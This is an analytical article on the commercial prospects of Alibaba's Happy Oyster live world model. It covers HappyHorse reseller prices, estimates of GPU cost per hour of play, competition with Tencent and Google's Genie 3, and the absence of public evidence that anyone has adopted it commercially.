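Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) explains why Alibaba reorganised. The company had concentrated on computing infrastructure and open-source models, and expected to profit as other people's use of AI grew. Demand grew quickly once AI agents became popular, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model lagged behind start-ups' models at programming. Alibaba's teams also held their computing resources separately, and only half the capacity was in use during the Lunar New Year holiday.

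Wu expects yearly cloud and AI revenue to pass $100 billion within five years, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Unveils 3D World Model Happy Oyster* (2026) puts this at about five times the current level, which would require growth of about 38% a year. Wu named MaaS as the main source of growth because companies increasingly treat tokens as a cost of production. The goal covers all of Alibaba's cloud and AI business, with no separate figure for Happy Oyster.

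Live video fits this plan in one respect, because it uses a great many tokens. In the earlier example based on Alibaba's Wan model, one second of 720p video contained 21,600 tokens, so an hour would contain about 78 million. Prices for text tokens don't apply to video tokens, because the network processes thousands of video tokens at once but writes text one token at a time. Still, a company with data centres to fill might like a product that keeps a GPU busy for as long as someone is playing.

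### HappyHorse already has a price

HappyHorse, Alibaba's model for finished video clips, appeared about a week before Happy Oyster. Wallstreetcn attributes both to the same team, and DIGITIMES reports that Alibaba's Future Life Lab developed HappyHorse. HappyHorse is much further along commercially, since several companies resell it at published prices.

| Version and seller | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second |
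|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse 1.0 on fal, Wavespeed and Atlas Cloud | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 on Kie | about $0.155 | about $0.265 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 on Cloudflare | $0.14 | $0.18 |

The prices for version 1.0 come from *HappyHorse 1.0 API Pricing*, a May comparison by Atlas Cloud. Atlas Cloud is one of the sellers, but it found Alibaba's own Qianwen service cheaper than any reseller. The prices for version 1.1 come from Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V*. A five-second clip at 720p costs 70 cents. Alibaba Cloud also includes HappyHorse 1.1 in a team subscription, at limited-time prices from 150 to 1,398 yuan (about $22 to $206) per person per month.

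In June Alibaba set up another unit, Token Foundry, to link its models, applications and model services more closely. DIGITIMES noted that HappyHorse overlapped with Wan, Tongyi's video generator, and that putting both teams in one unit could help Alibaba coordinate people and computing resources. Alibaba did not give that reason. If the team behind HappyHorse and Happy Oyster moved as a whole, Happy Oyster now competes for the same GPUs as two products that already have paying customers.

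### From film sketches to companion apps

The intended customers changed between April and July. In April, Alibaba Cloud recommended Happy Oyster for making films in real time, creating interactive dramas and prototyping game concepts. These are mostly jobs for professionals who would use the model for a few hours and then make something else from the result.

In July, IT之家 reported that the model was especially good at companionship with digital characters, staged drama and simulated first-person experiences. Alibaba now hoped that other companies would use it to build playable worlds, interactive dramas and AI companions. The live video is the finished product in such apps, and ordinary users might watch it for hours every week.

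A companion app could bring in far more revenue, but the model would have to be more consistent. A paying user would be disappointed if a companion's face or flat changed during a conversation, whereas a director can discard a bad take. The app would probably also need a language model to decide what the character says. Alibaba could sell that from the same platform, which may be part of the attraction.

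Alibaba has four possible routes to these customers.

Happy Oyster's website lets people try the model without writing software. The site gives Alibaba publicity, and Alibaba may also learn from it what people want to do with the model. The April launch text mentions no charge.

Businesses and developers reach the model through Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's model platform, where the July release was a limited test. Bailian normally charges for use. For language models, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists separate rates for input and output tokens, with higher rates for longer requests. Neither IT之家 nor 每日经济新闻 gave a price for Happy Oyster.

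Developers may also have trouble finding the service under its old name. Alibaba has since merged its platform brands into Qianwen AI Platform in mainland China and QwenCloud elsewhere, according to LiteLLM's *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*, the manual for a software library that connects to many AI services. Alibaba Cloud's documentation still uses the name Bailian.

Software kits for Android, iOS and the web let another company put a Happy Oyster world inside its own app. That company finds the users and decides how to charge them, and Alibaba can charge the company for the computing. This route best fits Wu's description of AI as a production cost.

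Resellers such as fal can reach customers who have no Alibaba account. fal offers model makers a share of revenue and help from its sales staff, and says its customers include companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on generated media. Its terms with Alibaba are not public. fal stopped supporting Happy Oyster within months, so this route has been unreliable so far.

### What an hour of play might cost

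The only published price for Happy Oyster is unusable. In July, fal listed the model at "$0 per compute seconds" on its reference page, but told developers in its instructions that it would bill them for every second they requested. That price was either a placeholder or a free trial.

At HappyHorse's price of 14 cents a second, an hour of 720p video costs $504. Almost nobody would pay that to play a game, so a live service has to be much cheaper than a clip generator like HappyHorse. It can be cheaper because a model built for live play uses only a few denoising steps, and because HappyHorse's price includes profit for Alibaba and the reseller.

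The computing cost can also be estimated directly:

cost per hour of play = GPUs per player × price of one GPU for an hour / share of time the GPUs are in use

The table assumes a data-centre GPU costs $3 an hour. Alibaba has not disclosed how many GPUs a Happy Oyster session needs, so the table gives figures for one GPU and for three. *Zing-1.0* reports that its own system uses three at a resolution below 720p.

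| | GPUs always in use | GPUs in use half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU per player | $3 | $6 |
| Three GPUs per player | $9 | $18 |

The second column matters because people play more at some times of day than at others. Alibaba needs enough GPUs for a busy evening, and many of them would sit idle at five in the morning unless another service could use them. Alibaba Cloud halves the price of some language-model jobs if the customer agrees to wait, because it can run them when GPUs are free. Live play can't be delayed, but a shared pool of GPUs, which ATH should make easier, would let Alibaba run those delayed jobs at night on the machines that served players in the evening.

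A downloaded game runs on the player's own computer, so another hour of play costs the studio almost nothing, apart from any online servers. The studio can therefore let most people play for free and earn its money from the few who buy things. With Happy Oyster, someone has to pay for GPU time during every hour that a non-paying player spends in a world. Two players on the same street can't share the GPU's work, because they walk and look in different directions and need different video.

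The same problem applies to drama. Suppose a producer makes a three-minute episode with HappyHorse at 720p and keeps one take out of ten. The ten takes cost $252, however many people watch the episode. If 100,000 viewers each direct their own three-minute version in Happy Oyster, they use 5,000 hours of live generation, which at $6 an hour costs $30,000, or 30 cents a viewer. Viewers might pay 30 cents for something special, but it would be hard to cover with advertising.

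For Happy Oyster to supply 1% of the $100 billion goal at $10 an hour, people would have to play for 100 million hours a year. With one GPU per player and half the capacity in use, that would take about 23,000 GPUs. This is possible for a company of Alibaba's size, but Happy Oyster would have to be a hit, and nothing published so far suggests that it will be.

Costs will probably fall. If better software let one GPU serve four players at once, the $6 in the table would become $1.50.

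### How much of Tencent's market it reaches

Wallstreetcn described Happy Oyster as aimed at games and films and named Tencent as a direct competitor. Tencent is the stronger company in games. In the third quarter of 2025 it reported games revenue of 42.8 billion yuan in China and 20.8 billion yuan abroad, a total of about $9 billion and a third of its revenue for the quarter. Wallstreetcn estimates that Alibaba's whole cloud and AI business earns about $20 billion a year.

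But most of Tencent's games revenue comes from players, who buy games and in-game items, while Alibaba wants to sell Happy Oyster to creators. The two companies compete for only some of the same customers.

| Who pays | What they pay for | Do Happy Oyster and Tencent compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Finished games and items in them | Hardly |
| Studios exploring an idea | Quick sketches of places and scenes | Yes, with HY-World 2.0 |
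| Studios building a game | Files for a game engine | No, since Happy Oyster exports only video |
| Drama and film producers | Footage and planning tools | Partly |
| App developers | Live characters and worlds inside an app | Partly, as cloud suppliers |

The clearest overlap is in early game design. A studio with a small budget for testing ideas could walk through a haunted monastery in Happy Oyster the same afternoon, or generate it with HY-World 2.0 and keep the files. But the budget for such tests is small compared with what players spend on games. Artists, programmers and marketing make up most of the cost of a large game, and a better early sketch saves only part of the spending on artists.

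Tencent also said in its third-quarter 2025 results that AI had made game and video production more efficient. Its studios can use Tencent's 3D tools without sending unreleased designs to a competitor's servers, so they are among the least likely customers for Happy Oyster. Small independent studios without their own AI teams are more promising.

Interactive drama could bring Alibaba and Tencent into closer competition. Tencent runs the streaming service Tencent Video, and Alibaba owns its rival Youku. Alibaba could offer Happy Oyster to drama producers and stream the resulting dramas on Youku, although it hasn't announced such a plan. A producer could equally use the model and sell the drama to Tencent.

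So Happy Oyster is "a push into Tencent's market" for creative tools and, to a lesser extent, video. It would threaten Tencent's income from games only if many people spent their time in generated worlds instead of playing Tencent's games. Those worlds would need rules and scores that stay consistent, which Happy Oyster can't yet provide without a conventional program alongside it.

### Selling access or giving the model away

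Alibaba keeps Happy Oyster on its own servers, whereas Tencent lets anyone download HY-World 2.0. This affects who pays for computing and who controls the product.

A studio that downloads HY-World 2.0 has to supply its own GPUs, so Tencent pays nothing for the worlds the studio generates and earns nothing directly from them. Tencent may benefit indirectly, for example if outside developers improve the software or get used to its tools and then buy its paid services. Games are also Tencent's main source of income, so cheaper ways to build them help the company even if it never sells the tools.

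Alibaba has less to gain from that approach. It used to rely on something similar, expecting open models to bring customers to its cloud, but Caixin's account suggests that the results disappointed it. With a closed model, Alibaba can charge by the minute, keep competitors from copying its work, and improve the model for every customer at once.

That last advantage is a risk for the customer. Suppose a studio releases a mystery game built on Happy Oyster and Alibaba updates the model a month later. The detective might walk faster, or a prompt that used to produce a quiet library might produce a crowded one. With downloaded software, the studio could keep the old version and wouldn't lose access if a supplier changed its plans. Anyone who had built on fal's version of Happy Oyster did lose access that way, and would have to connect the game to another host and might have to create the worlds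 again.

Closed access is less of a problem for short projects, because a designer who has saved a recording of the monastery no longer needs the model. It is a poor fit for a companion app, whose users expect the character to be the same next year. Alibaba's July pitch therefore depends on customers trusting that the service will last, and a limited test with no public price gives them little evidence that it will.

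Alibaba Cloud's platform also sells access to DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, language models from other Chinese companies, so Alibaba doesn't depend entirely on its own models succeeding. If an open world model became popular, Alibaba could host it and earn money from the computing.

### Google, AMAP and Ant Group

Google announced Genie 3 in August 2025, eight months before Happy Oyster. In January 2026 it opened Project Genie, an app built on Genie 3, to adults in the United States who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan, then about $250 a month. This let Google charge for live worlds without setting an hourly price. Subscribers pay for a bundle of AI services, and most use Project Genie, which is expensive to run, only occasionally. A 60-second limit on each session also keeps Google's costs down.

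Alibaba could copy this by adding Happy Oyster to a subscription, as it has done with HappyHorse. It doesn't have to match Google in mainland China, because Google doesn't offer its AI services there. Abroad, the two products appeal to somewhat different customers. Genie 3 is better at keeping places the same when users return to them and at handling collisions, while Happy Oyster follows the controls more accurately and allows longer sessions. Happy Oyster is also easier to build into another company's app because it has software kits, while Genie 3 is available only on Google's website.

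Some of the strongest price competition comes from within Alibaba. ABot-World-0, from its mapping division AMAP, is designed to run on one desktop GPU. If a model like that became good enough, players could run it on their own computers, as they do with ordinary games, and the app maker's hourly cost would almost disappear.

Ant Group, a financial technology company about one-third owned by Alibaba, has released LingBot-World 2.0 openly, and Tencent's HY-World 1.5 is also open. A company with GPUs can run either without paying for the model. This limits what Alibaba can charge, because customers will compare its price with the cost of running an open model themselves.

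The best reason to pay more for Happy Oyster is that it is clearly better than both of these open models at keeping a character on screen. That is worth paying for in a game or drama with a main character. But a competitor can close this gap with more training, so Alibaba may not benefit from it for long.

### Who is using it

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence of commercial adoption. Alibaba Cloud's launch text and the July reports mention no customers, released games or dramas, or user numbers. This doesn't rule out adoption. A company testing an unreleased game would have reasons to keep quiet, and the service on Bailian was open only to a limited group in July. But Alibaba readily advertises its successes, as it did when HappyHorse topped a ranking, and would probably have announced a well-known customer.

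The documented users are reviewers, benchmark researchers and one of fal's own marketers. fal names Adobe, Canva and Shopify as customers, but they use its general system for running AI models, and nothing connects them with Happy Oyster.

Heyn's guide gives an idea of how a small developer might work with the model. Its example games combine the model with other paid services, including an image generator for the first frame and an audio model for music. The guide also suggests using a coding agent to run the whole sequence. A host that sells all of these earns money from several steps of a project, even if the world model is free at first.

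The guide's prompts also point to a legal difficulty. They specify scenes in the style of familiar kinds of game but exclude readable logos and recognisable characters. That is sensible for a demonstration, but a prompt can't guarantee that none will appear. A studio can inspect every picture in a conventional game before release. With Happy Oyster, a player might meet a character who looks like one owned by another company, and the studio would have had no chance to remove it.

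I found no survey of developers' opinions on Happy Oyster, so I don't know which of these drawbacks matters most to them. The missing price is probably the first obstacle for anyone planning a product. Developers can test the picture and controls in an afternoon, but they can't decide what to charge users until they know what each hour of use will cost.
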